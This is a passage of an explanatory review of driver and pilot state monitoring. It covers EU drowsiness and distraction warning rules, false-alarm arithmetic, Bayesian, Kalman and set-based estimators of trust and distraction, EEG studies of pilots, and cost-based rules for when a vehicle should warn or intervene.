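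Researchers can also ask people to rate their own workload. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People normally complete it after the task, so one score covers a period in which the load may have risen and fallen several times. Another method is to add a small extra task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity, although the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure.

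*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out a reference method for measuring drowsiness, which manufacturers must use or match. Test participants rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". Once they reach 6, they give a rating about every five minutes, and each rating counts for the previous five minutes. Manufacturers may instead use EEG, PERCLOS or video that at least three sleep experts have judged independently, if they show that the threshold is equivalent.

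Self-rating depends on a sleepy person's judgement, and the question itself may wake the person slightly. Ratings five minutes apart also cannot show whether a warning came in the right minute. If a manufacturer checks a camera system's PERCLOS-based warnings against PERCLOS itself, close agreement is little evidence that the warnings track sleepiness.

### A wristband test with four drivers

A detector also has to work for people whose data its designers never collected. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling*, tested this on public highways, whereas most earlier studies had used simulators. Four men drove a Toyota Prius with Level 2 software while wearing a wristband that recorded skin conductance, heart rate, skin temperature, blood volume in the wrist and acceleration in three directions.

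A co-pilot took each driver through 16 scenarios that varied where the driver looked, whether his hands were on the wheel, and whether he was deliberately inattentive or faced an unexpected event. The software cut the recordings into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 3 seconds. It turned each signal into an image in which every pixel compares two moments in the window. An existing image-recognition network extracted features from the images, and a small classifier sorted each window into one of four levels of awareness.

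| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same driver | 92.68% on average (87.52% to 96.52%) |
| One other driver | 40.62% to 63.52% |
| The three other drivers | about 54% on average (45.23% to 57.55%) |

The general models did learn something, since always guessing a driver's most common level would have been right between 31% and 36% of the time. However, their errors were very uneven. They recognised 96% of the lowest-awareness windows for one driver and 49% for another.

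Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that driver monitoring should be tailored to each driver. Their result for new drivers supports this, but the 92.68% for personal models may be too high. Neighbouring 30-second windows share 27 seconds of data, and the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random, so many test windows were almost copies of training windows. The score may partly reflect this overlap, or a slow drift in skin temperature. The general models did not have this advantage, because their training excluded the new driver. A stricter test would train personal models on one day's driving and test them on another's.

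A classifier could also have used the acceleration signals to tell scenarios apart by arm position, because only some scenarios required hands on the wheel. The study used about four hours of windowed data from four men, all experienced with the software, so it cannot show how well wristbands would work for drivers in general.

Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adapting it to each driver, but the new data is difficult to label. In the experiment, the scenarios and a co-pilot provided a basis for the labels. An ordinary car has neither, so its model would have to learn what its driver is like when inattentive without anyone confirming when the driver was inattentive.

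### The EU's drowsiness warning

Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new types of car in the EU in July 2022. FIA's *ADAC Investigates Sensors That Could Prevent Crashes Caused by Fatigue or Distraction* reports that they became compulsory for all new vehicles in July 2024. The rule applies to vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. The system must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. It must analyse the vehicle's behaviour, typically steering or lane position, and manufacturers may add physiological measures. The driver may be able to silence the warnings, but they normally return when the car is next started.

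The pass mark for drowsiness warning systems is low. Manufacturers test at least ten people and calculate each person's sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which the system gave a warning. The average must exceed 40%, or 35% on an open road. If ten people in a simulator have one drowsy episode each, a system that misses five of the ten episodes passes. A system can also pass if the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval exceeds 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The European Commission prefers this second test because it takes differences between drivers into account. The Commission justifies the modest requirements on the grounds that the systems measure drowsiness indirectly, drowsiness affects people differently and the technology is immature.

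The scoring is also lenient about what counts as a success. A warning is correct if the rating before or after it is at least 7, whereas a miss normally requires a rating of at least 8. The rule says that designs should avoid or minimise errors, but it sets no pass mark for false alarms. A system that sounded a warning every five minutes, regardless of the driver's state, would score 100% for sensitivity.

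### The EU's distraction warning

The distraction warning became mandatory for new vehicle types on 7 July 2024 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2026, the dates given in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023). The details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). They confirm the time limits that are usually reported, but apply them only to certain directions of gaze:

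- At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn after at most 3.5 seconds.
- From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h, it must warn after at most 6 seconds.
- Both limits may be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has documented.

Because of the step between the two limits, a car travels farther in the permitted time at 49 km/h (about 82 metres in 6 seconds) than at 50 km/h (about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds).

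The timer runs only while the driver looks into the lower part of the cabin, more than 30 degrees below eye level. This area normally excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The system therefore need not warn a driver who gazes at a field through the side window. Manufacturers may extend the area, warn sooner or add other triggers. ERR News' *Driver warning systems mandatory for all new vehicles in Estonia from July*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, mentions yawning, smoking and phone calls as possible triggers, but the regulation requires none of them.

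The rule covers only long glances. A driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one has their eyes off the road three-quarters of the time, but no warning is required if the manufacturer sets the timer to reset after one second of looking up. The European Commission plans to adopt requirements for intermittent and cognitive distraction by July 2027.

To check a system, at least one test driver looks at up to 14 kinds of place in the cabin, including the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, at both a lower and a higher speed. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair apart from eyebrows, so the test leaves out several things that make faces hard for a camera to read. A system fails if it misses the same place at the same speed in the first test and both retests. Manufacturers must also submit their own evidence from a representative group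 of drivers. Like the official drowsiness test, this one counts missed warnings but sets no limit on false ones.

Depending on the manufacturer, the driver can switch off either the warning or the whole system, and whichever was switched off comes back on each time the vehicle is started. The system may also switch off automatically while an assistance system with its own suitable monitoring is steering and controlling speed. The approach is spreading beyond Europe. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists a UN regulation, based on the EU text, that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in March 2026.

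### Why most alarms can be false

A test that counts only misses says little about what drivers will experience, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose that drivers are inattentive 2% of the time, and that a detector is right 95% of the time whether they are attentive or not. Out of 10,000 checks, the driver is inattentive in 200, and the detector raises a correct alarm in 190 of them. The driver is attentive in the other 9,800, and the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of those, or 490. Only 190 of the 680 alarms are correct:

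P(inattentive | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%

Even catching every inattentive driver would raise the share of correct alarms only to 29%. To make 90% of alarms correct while still catching 95% of inattention, the detector would have to classify attentive drivers correctly 99.8% of the time. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since the driver is inattentive in only about one in 930 checks that raise no alarm.

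The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common inattention is. If drivers were inattentive 20% of the time, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector tested on volunteers who spend half the session looking away will therefore seem much more reliable than it would be on an ordinary commute. Combining several readings over time can remove many false alarms, but not those caused by something that affects every reading, such as sunglasses.

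### False warnings and the off switch

Independent evidence on false warnings comes mainly from surveys and individual road tests. *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, describes a survey of 4,553 German drivers by the research firm Uscale. More than eight in ten were satisfied with their assistance systems overall. 43% reported attention warnings that they could not understand or see a reason for, though this figure may refer only to dissatisfied users. An unexplained warning may also be correct, because distracted people may not notice that their attention has drifted.

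IBTimes UK's *Every New EU Car Now Watches Your Every Move, Raising Questions About Car Data Privacy* reports that an Xpeng P7+ driven by the Belgian magazine Gocar.be reacted to glances at the landscape and at the infotainment screen. In *To najbardziej wkurza kierowców w nowych autach*, a writer for the Polish site Interia describes a Japanese SUV that warned him about loss of concentration while he was following a curved motorway link and looking where the road led. EU law requires a warning for a long look at a low-mounted screen but generally not for looking out of the windows, so these cars either went beyond the legal minimum or misjudged the gaze when they reacted to drivers looking outside.

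Estimates of how many drivers switch off assistance systems vary widely. Interia reports that six in ten of the 2,000 drivers surveyed by the Australian insurer IAG turn off driver aids, and that 38% find them distracting. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save Their Lives* (2026) puts the share at one in five. Both figures cover safety technology in general, not the distraction warning specifically. In the Uscale survey, just over a quarter of drivers switched off the speed-limit assistant, and 79% of those blamed its repeated warning sounds. ERR News reports that some drivers switch off the distraction warning because they find it intrusive, but gives no numbers.

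A driver who does this loses the correct warnings along with the false ones until the car is next started. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, has therefore begun to treat needless alerts as a safety problem. According to Dagens PS, it is collecting data on false warnings and unwanted interventions on public roads during 2026, and aims to include real-world performance in its ratings from 2029. Manufacturers would then lose points for warning attentive drivers, which the EU's approval tests do not penalise.

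## Estimating states that cannot be measured directly

A driver who looks away from the road may be distracted or may be checking a mirror, and a system cannot tell which from one camera reading. A state-aware system therefore keeps an estimate of the driver's state and updates it with each reading. Several weak signs can then add up to strong evidence, while the effect of a single odd reading fades.

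### Predict, then correct

Engineers call the software that does this a filter. It repeatedly predicts how the state has probably changed since the last reading, then corrects that prediction by shifting it towards the states that make the new reading more likely.

Take a filter with only two states, attentive and distracted, that updates once a second. The figures are for illustration only. At the start, the chance that the driver is distracted is 0.10. From one second to the next, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability 0.05, and a distracted driver stays distracted with probability 0.80. The camera reports "eyes off road" with probability 0.7 if the driver is distracted and 0.1 if the driver is attentive. The prediction step gives:

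predicted chance of distraction = (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.125

If the camera then reports eyes off road, Bayes' rule gives the corrected belief:

new belief = (0.7 × 0.125) ÷ (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875) = 0.50

Another such reading raises the belief to about 0.84, and it falls again when the driver looks back at the road.

| Second | Camera reading | Chance of distraction after predicting | After correcting |
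|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eyes off road | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Eyes off road | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Eyes on road | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 4 | Eyes on road | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The filter can also detect a driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one, a pattern the EU's timer may miss. The estimated probability that this driver is distracted reaches 0.50 at the first reading and stays at or above that level, because one glance at the road does not offset three seconds of looking down.

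The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities, and each reading must add new evidence. Two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same glance, so a filter that counted them separately would multiply the odds of distraction by 7 twice for one glance. The filter also cannot correct a lasting error, such as one caused by sunglasses, because its model has no state in which the camera gives wrong readings.

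### Trust on a continuous scale

Trust comes in degrees, so two states describe it poorly. A Kalman filter instead stores a best estimate and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The prediction step moves the estimate and usually increases the variance. When an observation is on the same scale as the estimate, the correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

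K = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of observation)

Suppose the filter predicts that a driver's trust is 60 out of 100, with a variance of 100. The driver's behaviour suggests 80, but this observation is less reliable, with a variance of 300. K is then 0.25, the new estimate is 65, and the variance falls to 75. A more reliable observation would have moved the estimate further.

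Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list ten earlier cognitive state estimators for people working with automation. Seven estimate trust and four estimate workload. One, by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), uses a Kalman filter to estimate trust in a simulated Level 3 car.

Eighty people each made two drives with 12 events per drive. The car could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it sounded an alarm and the driver had to take over. One group had only correct alarms. For the others, four of the 12 events were false alarms, missed obstacles or a mixture. While the car drove itself, participants earned points by finding the letter Q among Os on a separate screen.

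The filter predicted trust after each event from trust before it and from whether the alarm was correct, false or missing. It then corrected this prediction using three observations: the share of time the driver looked at the letter screen, the share of time the automation was on, and the rate at which the driver scored points. It treated an increase in any of them as a sign of greater trust.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to 76 participants and tested it on the other four. The typical error was below 10 points on the 100-point scale for one person and below 20 for the other three. Estimates that started far from the person's reported trust tended to move closer as the drive went on, although 12 events were not enough for one of the four.

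A test on four people is weak evidence about drivers in general. The "true" trust values were also partly constructed. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each drive and said after most events whether their trust had risen or fallen. The researchers then worked backwards from the questionnaire, counting each step of reported change as a fixed number of points.

The filter also requires information about when the car has made a mistake. The simulator supplied this automatically, but a production car would have to identify its own mistakes. A false alarm is easy to identify once the car reaches the supposed obstacle and the road is empty. A missed obstacle is harder, because it may go undetected until the driver brakes suddenly.

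### Ranges in place of probabilities

A Kalman filter normally treats errors as random draws from a bell curve whose width must be estimated from data. Jeevanandam and Jain argue that one person's driving rarely provides enough data for this. They instead set a limit on each error, without assuming which errors within that limit are more likely. The estimate is then the set of all values the state could have, given the model and the observations.

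They describe trust, perceived risk and workload on scales from 0 to 1, each with its own version of the same linear equation:

next value = a × present value + b × task complexity + c + error, where the error is at most ε in either direction

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The number a determines how slowly the state changes, b is the effect of a difficult stretch of road, and c is a constant. The model makes the simplifying assumption that the three states do not affect one another directly, based on earlier evidence that trust and workload are only weakly linked.

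For example, suppose a driver's trust is between 0.60 and 0.70, with a = 0.9, b = −0.05, c = 0.08 and ε = 0.01. The car enters roadworks, which count as a task complexity of 1. The lowest possible trust is now (0.9 × 0.60) − 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.56, and the highest is (0.9 × 0.70) − 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.67. If the driver leaves the automation on, which they would do only with trust above 0.62, the set of possible values narrows to between 0.62 and 0.67.

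The experiment used a driving simulator and 20 people aged 19 to 33. Each made one continuous drive through a city, where roadworks sometimes forced the car into the opposite lane. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked. At certain red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The car was nominally at Level 3, but participants had to keep paying attention, as drivers must at Level 2.

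The first part of each drive served to fit a personal model in three stages:

1. Find the values of a, b and c that best predict the person's ratings.
2. Find the smallest error limits that keep every rating, with its own margin of error, inside the predicted range.
3. Fit a decision tree, with at most two splits, that relates the three states to whether the automation was on.

In one participant's tree, the automation was more likely to be on when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. The estimator tracked only the states in the tree, so it produced no running estimate of this person's workload. During the rest of the drive, it updated its estimates every second from the road conditions and the person's use of the automation, and again whenever the person gave a rating. Each update took less than 0.07 seconds.

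### How well the sets performed

Jeevanandam and Jain left out five of the 20 participants. Two crashed, and three gave the decision tree nothing to learn from because they never switched the automation on or off in the first part of the drive. A driver who never switches it off may trust it too much, so the method lacks data on some of the people for whom an estimate would be most useful.

The main measure was consistency, the share of a person's later ratings that were compatible with at least part of the estimated set. It was at least 75% for 11 participants, including four at 100%. Two of the 14 people with individual results had a consistency of only 50%. Each person gave only a few ratings in the test period, so one incompatible rating could lower the score by 25 percentage points.

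Large sets also pass the overlap test easily. Two of the four people with perfect consistency had sets that covered, on average, more than a third of all possible values. The best result combined perfect consistency with a set that covered 0.42% of the possible combinations of trust and risk. A square set of that size would span about 6.5% of each scale, which is still precise.

The second test measured whether the estimates could predict if the automation would be on 15 to 60 seconds later. Jeevanandam and Jain compared their method with a particle filter, which represents a belief about the driver's state with 1,000 guesses. The filter updates each guess according to the model, adds random error, and gives more weight to guesses that fit what the driver does. They also compared their method with the personal model without any updates during the test period. The scores below show how often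 a method gave a higher probability of the automation being on to a moment when it was on than to one when it was off. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Seconds ahead | Model without updates, mean (median) | Particle filter, mean (median) | Set method, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.75) |
| 30 | 0.67 (0.74) | 0.71 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.76) |
| 45 | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.90) |
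| 60 | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.80) | 0.82 (0.87) |

The set method had the highest mean score at every interval, but its median was no better than the particle filter's at 15 or 30 seconds. Its lead was larger at 45 and 60 seconds, though scores varied so much between people that a difference of 0.06 in the mean could be due to chance.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the particle filter. Its random errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the set method's maximum error, so about a third of them were larger than the set method allowed. A particle filter with smaller errors might have done better. The set method also still used probabilities to make forecasts, since it treated every value in a box around the set as equally likely.

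Surprisingly, forecasts improved as they reached further ahead, probably because the longer intervals were scored on moments that were easier to predict. The median for the model without updates also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82, even though its forecast for a given moment was the same at every interval. Jeevanandam and Jain instead attribute the improvement to the growing record of when the driver used the automation.

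The largest gap in the evidence is that the automation never failed, although participants did not know it wouldn't. Because they saw no errors and the model's only input was the roadworks, the model cannot predict how far trust falls after a missed obstacle or how quickly it recovers. The experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues did include failures, but only in the collision alarm. The estimates also did not change anything the car did, so it remains unknown whether they would make driving safer.

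### Has the pilot processed the alert?

In a cockpit, it is often useful to know whether a pilot noticed and understood a particular event. For example, we cannot tell from the actions of the Air France 447 crew whether they missed the stall warning or misunderstood it. In *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish these cases by combining EEG with a simulation of what a pilot should be thinking.

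The simulation runs on ACT-R, a widely used software model of human cognition with separate modules for hearing, vision, memory and movement. When a fuel pump fails, for example, the simulated pilot hears the alert, looks at the warning display, reads the message, calls up the checklist and memorises its first item, which is to press the pump's button. After 25 seconds, the software checks whether the real pilot has pressed the button, but the simulation cannot show why a pilot has not done so.

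The EEG was meant to provide the explanation. Before the flight, participants counted rare target tones among frequent tones they could ignore. Software learned to distinguish the brain's responses to the two kinds of tone, using activity from 150 to 550 milliseconds after each one. During the flight, it classified the response to each alert or radio message as more like the response to a target tone (relevant) or a frequent tone (irrelevant).

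Twenty-four aircrew, mostly military pilots, flew a simulated business jet alone. The analysis excluded three of them because the software could not reliably separate the tones in their cases, partly due to technical faults. It covered ten events for each of the remaining 21, or 210 in all. A version of the simulation in which every pilot responded correctly matched 72% of what the pilots did. Adding the EEG raised this to 87%.

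That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the EEG could raise the score but never lower it. An event counted as explained if the pilot responded wrongly or not at all and the EEG response looked "irrelevant", but an "irrelevant" EEG response did not lower the score when the pilot responded correctly.

The published counts of 162 correct matches and 58 unexplained events are inconsistent, and only the second fits the 72%. Using that count, the EEG explained 30 of the 58 failures, while a coin toss would have explained about 29. The EEG result was also not significantly related to whether the pilot failed to respond or responded incorrectly, although a pilot who has not processed an alert should be more likely to do nothing.

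Accuracy on the tones themselves was 86%, which is also hard to interpret. Klaproth and colleagues put the threshold for beating chance at 78%, but the ignorable tones so outnumbered the targets that always answering "ignorable" would score 82% to 89%, unless the scoring gave both kinds of tone equal weight.

The study shows how a system could combine brain signals with knowledge of the task, but it does not show that such a system can detect a missed alert. To show that, the EEG would have to look "irrelevant" much more often for missed alerts than for alerts the pilot handled properly. All the analysis took place after the flights. Klaproth and colleagues expect that pilots may need to repeat the tone exercise before each flight because EEG patterns change from day to day.

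Their paper distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as why a pilot did not react, and another kind of evidence can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from random errors in the measurements. Eye tracking, for instance, could show whether a pilot looked at the warning display after the alert, which would reduce the epistemic uncertainty even if the EEG remained as noisy as before.

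### Differences between people

A model of the average driver works from the first minute but may fit a particular driver badly, as in the wristband study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues. Two people with the same level of trust may also act differently.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a model with personal thresholds to each of 16 people. In this earlier model, a person uses the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. Each person's model needs only 12 numbers, which can be estimated from about eight minutes of their driving. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most participants' choices, while workload mattered for only one. They suspect that this is because participants had no second task, so workload could matter more in ordinary driving.

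Eight minutes is short, but it has to include changes in behaviour and several ratings. Like Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) suggests adapting a general model to each driver instead, but says its predictions are not yet good enough for real use.

### What people say about themselves

All of these trust estimators learned from people's ratings of their own trust, and researchers judged them partly or wholly by how well they matched such ratings. But two drivers with the same level of trust may give different ratings, and a person may not notice a change in their own trust. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) criticises earlier work for mostly measuring trust before and after an experiment, which misses how it rises and falls in between.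 Asking more often would capture those changes, but a car cannot keep interrupting its driver with a questionnaire.

Ratings can also contradict behaviour. In the study by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, one of the four test participants reported less trust after a false alarm, but then used the automation more, looked at the letter screen more and scored more points. The filter raised its estimate of trust, which counted as an error because the participant's rating had fallen. For safety, the behaviour matters more than the rating, because a driver who claims to be wary but keeps looking at another screen will still be slow to notice a hazard.

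Researchers would therefore do better to judge an estimator by how well it provides the information the car needs. If the estimator has to predict whether a driver will notice a hazard, they can test that prediction directly. Ratings, each with a margin of error like those Jeevanandam and Jain attach, would still help to explain the driver's behaviour.

### When the estimator does not know

The two-state filter assigns all probability to "attentive" and "distracted", even when the driver is neither. A driver who has fainted and slumped forward would produce repeated "eyes off road" readings, and the filter would report a 96% chance of distraction. Adding a third state for incapacity would help here, but no list of states covers everything that can happen to a person.

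A filter can, however, check how well its whole model fits, because the denominator of Bayes' rule is the total probability of the reading across all the states in the model. One improbable reading means little, but a long run of them suggests that the driver is in a condition the model does not include, or that a sensor has failed.

The filter should also report how much evidence supports its belief. If the camera can no longer detect the driver's eyes, only the prediction step continues, and in the example the belief drifts towards 0.20, the long-run share of time a driver in this model is distracted. Mixed readings from a working camera could produce the same number. The decision software needs to distinguish these cases because a second sensor could resolve the first but might add little in the second. A useful output would therefore include the time since the last valid reading and change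 to "unknown" once that time is too long.

When an estimator represents a driver's trust as a set of possible values, a contradiction between the model and the driver's responses shows up as an empty set. For example, if the model puts trust between 0.62 and 0.67 but the driver's rating allows only 0.45 to 0.55, no value satisfies both. When the driver's behaviour produces an empty set, Jeevanandam and Jain's estimator temporarily widens the estimate to cover both the prediction and the values compatible with that behaviour. At the next rating, it refits the personal model to all the data so far. This happened twice for one participant, and the error limits grew, so the later sets were wider and less informative.

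Refitting is sensible if the model never described the person well. But the same contradiction could arise because a driver whom the model had described well has become ill. Refitting the estimator to the new behaviour would then widen its limits until the symptoms looked normal for that driver.

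## Deciding when to help

An estimate of the driver's state is useful only if it changes what the system does. Suppose the car ahead has stopped and the system estimates a 0.50 probability that the driver is distracted. A warning would be needless if the driver has already seen the stopped car, but silence could lead to a crash if they haven't. The system needs a rule that weighs these two errors to decide whether to warn.

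### One time limit for every driver

Conventional collision warnings use vehicle measures alone. The usual one is the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car that is 60 metres from a stationary lorry and approaching at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The system sounds a warning when this time falls below a fixed limit, whoever is driving.

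To set the limit, the designer has to assume how soon the driver will brake after the warning. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so braking must begin at a time to collision of at least 1.25 seconds. A driver who brakes one second after the warning therefore needs it at 2.25 seconds, while a driver who takes 2.5 seconds needs it at 3.75 seconds. With a limit of 2.25 seconds, the warning would come too late for the slower driver, but with a limit of 3.75 seconds, attentive drivers would hear warnings as they approached an ordinary queue.

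A state-aware system can use the later limit for attentive drivers and the earlier one for distracted drivers. If it never warns later than a conventional system would, a distracted driver whom the monitor mistakes for attentive is no worse off than in a conventional car.

Euro NCAP's 2026 rating scheme rewards manufacturers for linking driver monitoring to assistance, so that a distracted driver can get a collision warning earlier. The EU's compulsory distraction warning, by contrast, responds to a long look down whether or not there is anything ahead. Euro NCAP's decision to reward the link is not evidence that earlier warnings prevent crashes.

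### Weighing needless help against missing help

A more general rule compares the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of doing nothing. Let b be the probability that the driver needs help. C_false is the cost of acting when the driver does not need help, and C_miss is the cost of not acting when they do:

expected cost of acting = (1 − b) × C_false

expected cost of not acting = b × C_miss

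The system should act when the second cost is larger than the first, so when b × C_miss > (1 − b) × C_false. Collecting the terms in b gives:

b > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a designer does not have to express them in money or injuries. The figures below are illustrative and assume a hazard ahead.

| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act when b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
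| Warning | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Steering intervention | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

A needless steering movement has a much higher cost than a needless warning because it could push the car into another lane, while the warning is just annoying. C_miss is slightly lower for steering on the assumption that an intervention this late cannot prevent every crash.

A distracted driver needs help when there is a hazard ahead, so the belief from the two-state filter described earlier can serve as b. After one "eyes off road" reading, the belief is 0.50, which justifies a warning but not steering. After the second, it is 0.84, which justifies both.

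| Second | Chance of distraction | Warning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.41 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.16 | No | No |

The system must also account for uncertainty about the hazard itself. Suppose the probability that an object on the radar is a real obstacle is 0.1, and the probability that the driver is distracted is 0.84. If the two are independent, the probability that the driver needs help is only 0.084, which is too low even for a warning.

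At a belief of exactly 0.20, four out of five warnings would be needless. That may be acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but C_false should also include the risk that annoyed drivers switch the system off. If including that risk raised C_false from 1 to 4, the warning threshold would rise to 0.50.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If drivers were distracted in only half of the cases in which the filter gave a probability of 0.84, the expected cost of steering would be 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, against 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for not steering, but the system would still steer. A designer therefore has to check how often drivers are distracted when the filter gives a high probability before letting the system steer on that basis.

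### Hold times and cooldowns

In the four-second example, the steering intervention starts at second 2 and stops at second 3. The driver would feel a brief tug on the wheel, and more tugs if the belief kept crossing 0.75. One remedy is to use a lower threshold for stopping than for starting. If the intervention starts above 0.75 and stops below 0.40, it continues through second 3, when the belief is 0.41, and stops at second 4.

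Another remedy is a hold time, which is how long the evidence must stay above the threshold before help begins. A cooldown sets a minimum interval between one start and the next. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, use both in a system that helps people operate two robot arms remotely. Their software estimates the probabilities of seven states from the operator's face, heart, breathing and arm movements. It adds the probabilities of being fatigued, frustrated, stressed or sad to get p_adverse, and starts to help when two conditions are true:

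lowest p_adverse during the last H seconds > θ

time since help last started ≥ C

H is the hold time, θ the threshold and C the cooldown. The hold time is one second, and a single reading below the threshold or a long gap in the data restarts it. Once help has started, a fall in p_adverse does not end it. One robot arm completes its planned movement unless an error occurs or the operator stops it, so a single low reading does not return control to the operator partway through.

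Holds and cooldowns can both delay help that a person needs. A car at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during a one-second hold. That delay is acceptable before a suggestion to take a break, but not before emergency braking. A cooldown could block help in a second emergency shortly after the first. Holds and cooldowns are better suited to responding to workload or tiredness, where a few seconds rarely matter.

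### Giving work back to a disengaged operator

Adaptive automation changes how much of the work it does, or how it does it, during operation. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes it from static automation, whose share of the work stays fixed, and adaptable automation, which the pilot adjusts by hand. An adaptive system might help by taking over tasks when a pilot is overloaded and returning some when the pilot has too little to do.

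NASA researchers built an early system of this kind. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used EEG to switch a task between manual and automatic control. They compared several measures of engagement, and this one worked best:

engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Beta waves (about 13 to 22 hertz) tend to increase with arousal. Alpha waves (8 to 13 hertz) and theta waves (4 to 8 hertz) are slower. The index falls when they strengthen relative to beta waves.

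Under negative feedback, the system gave the task to the person when the index fell and to the computer when it rose. As with a thermostat, each switch should push engagement back towards its earlier level. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so an engaged person kept the task and a disengaged person lost it. If the index measured engagement, negative feedback should produce frequent switches and positive feedback longer periods in one mode. Pope and colleagues judged each index by how clearly it produced this pattern.

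Their study therefore tested the index, but not whether the switching helped anyone. Freeman (1995) notes in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* that the study had only six participants, and repeated it with 36 students while also measuring performance. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. The computer updated one of three engagement indices every two seconds and switched the task according to whether the index was rising or falling.

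Tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, 8% lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Technical problems limited this comparison to 18 students. The difference did not depend significantly on which index was used, although only the index that Pope and colleagues had favoured produced the expected switching pattern. Positive feedback is also a weak comparison because it does the opposite of what a designer would want, so the difference might mean that negative feedback helped people or that positive feedback made their tracking worse.

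The thermostat rule would also be dangerous in some real vehicles. Returning a simple tracking task to a bored student may restore their attention, but returning the steering to a driver who is falling asleep could cause a crash. Because both people might have the same low index, the system has to estimate whether the person can still do the task safely, as well as how engaged they are.

### Separating the timing from the help

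People may do better with state-triggered help simply because they get help. To test whether the timing matters, an experiment needs a group that gets the same help all the time or at moments unrelated to their state.

Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, made this comparison with the NASA index. Thirty-six students did the joystick task while counting occasional high tones. For 12 of them, their own EEG switched the joystick task between manual and automatic. Another 12 each got the exact schedule of switches that one person in the first group had produced. The last 12 got random schedules with about the same number of switches.

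Tracking error averaged 8.55 when a person's own EEG controlled the switches, 11.06 when the switches followed another person's schedule and 10.45 when they followed a random schedule. These averages combine trials with negative and positive feedback, and error was lowest with a person's own EEG under negative feedback. The own-EEG group also reported lower workload than the other two. The first two groups had identical schedules, so the result is good evidence that matching the switches to the individual mattered.

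However, under negative feedback the task switched between the person and the automation about 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. Pilots could hardly work with an autopilot that switched this often. A hold time would slow the switching but might also remove some of the benefit.

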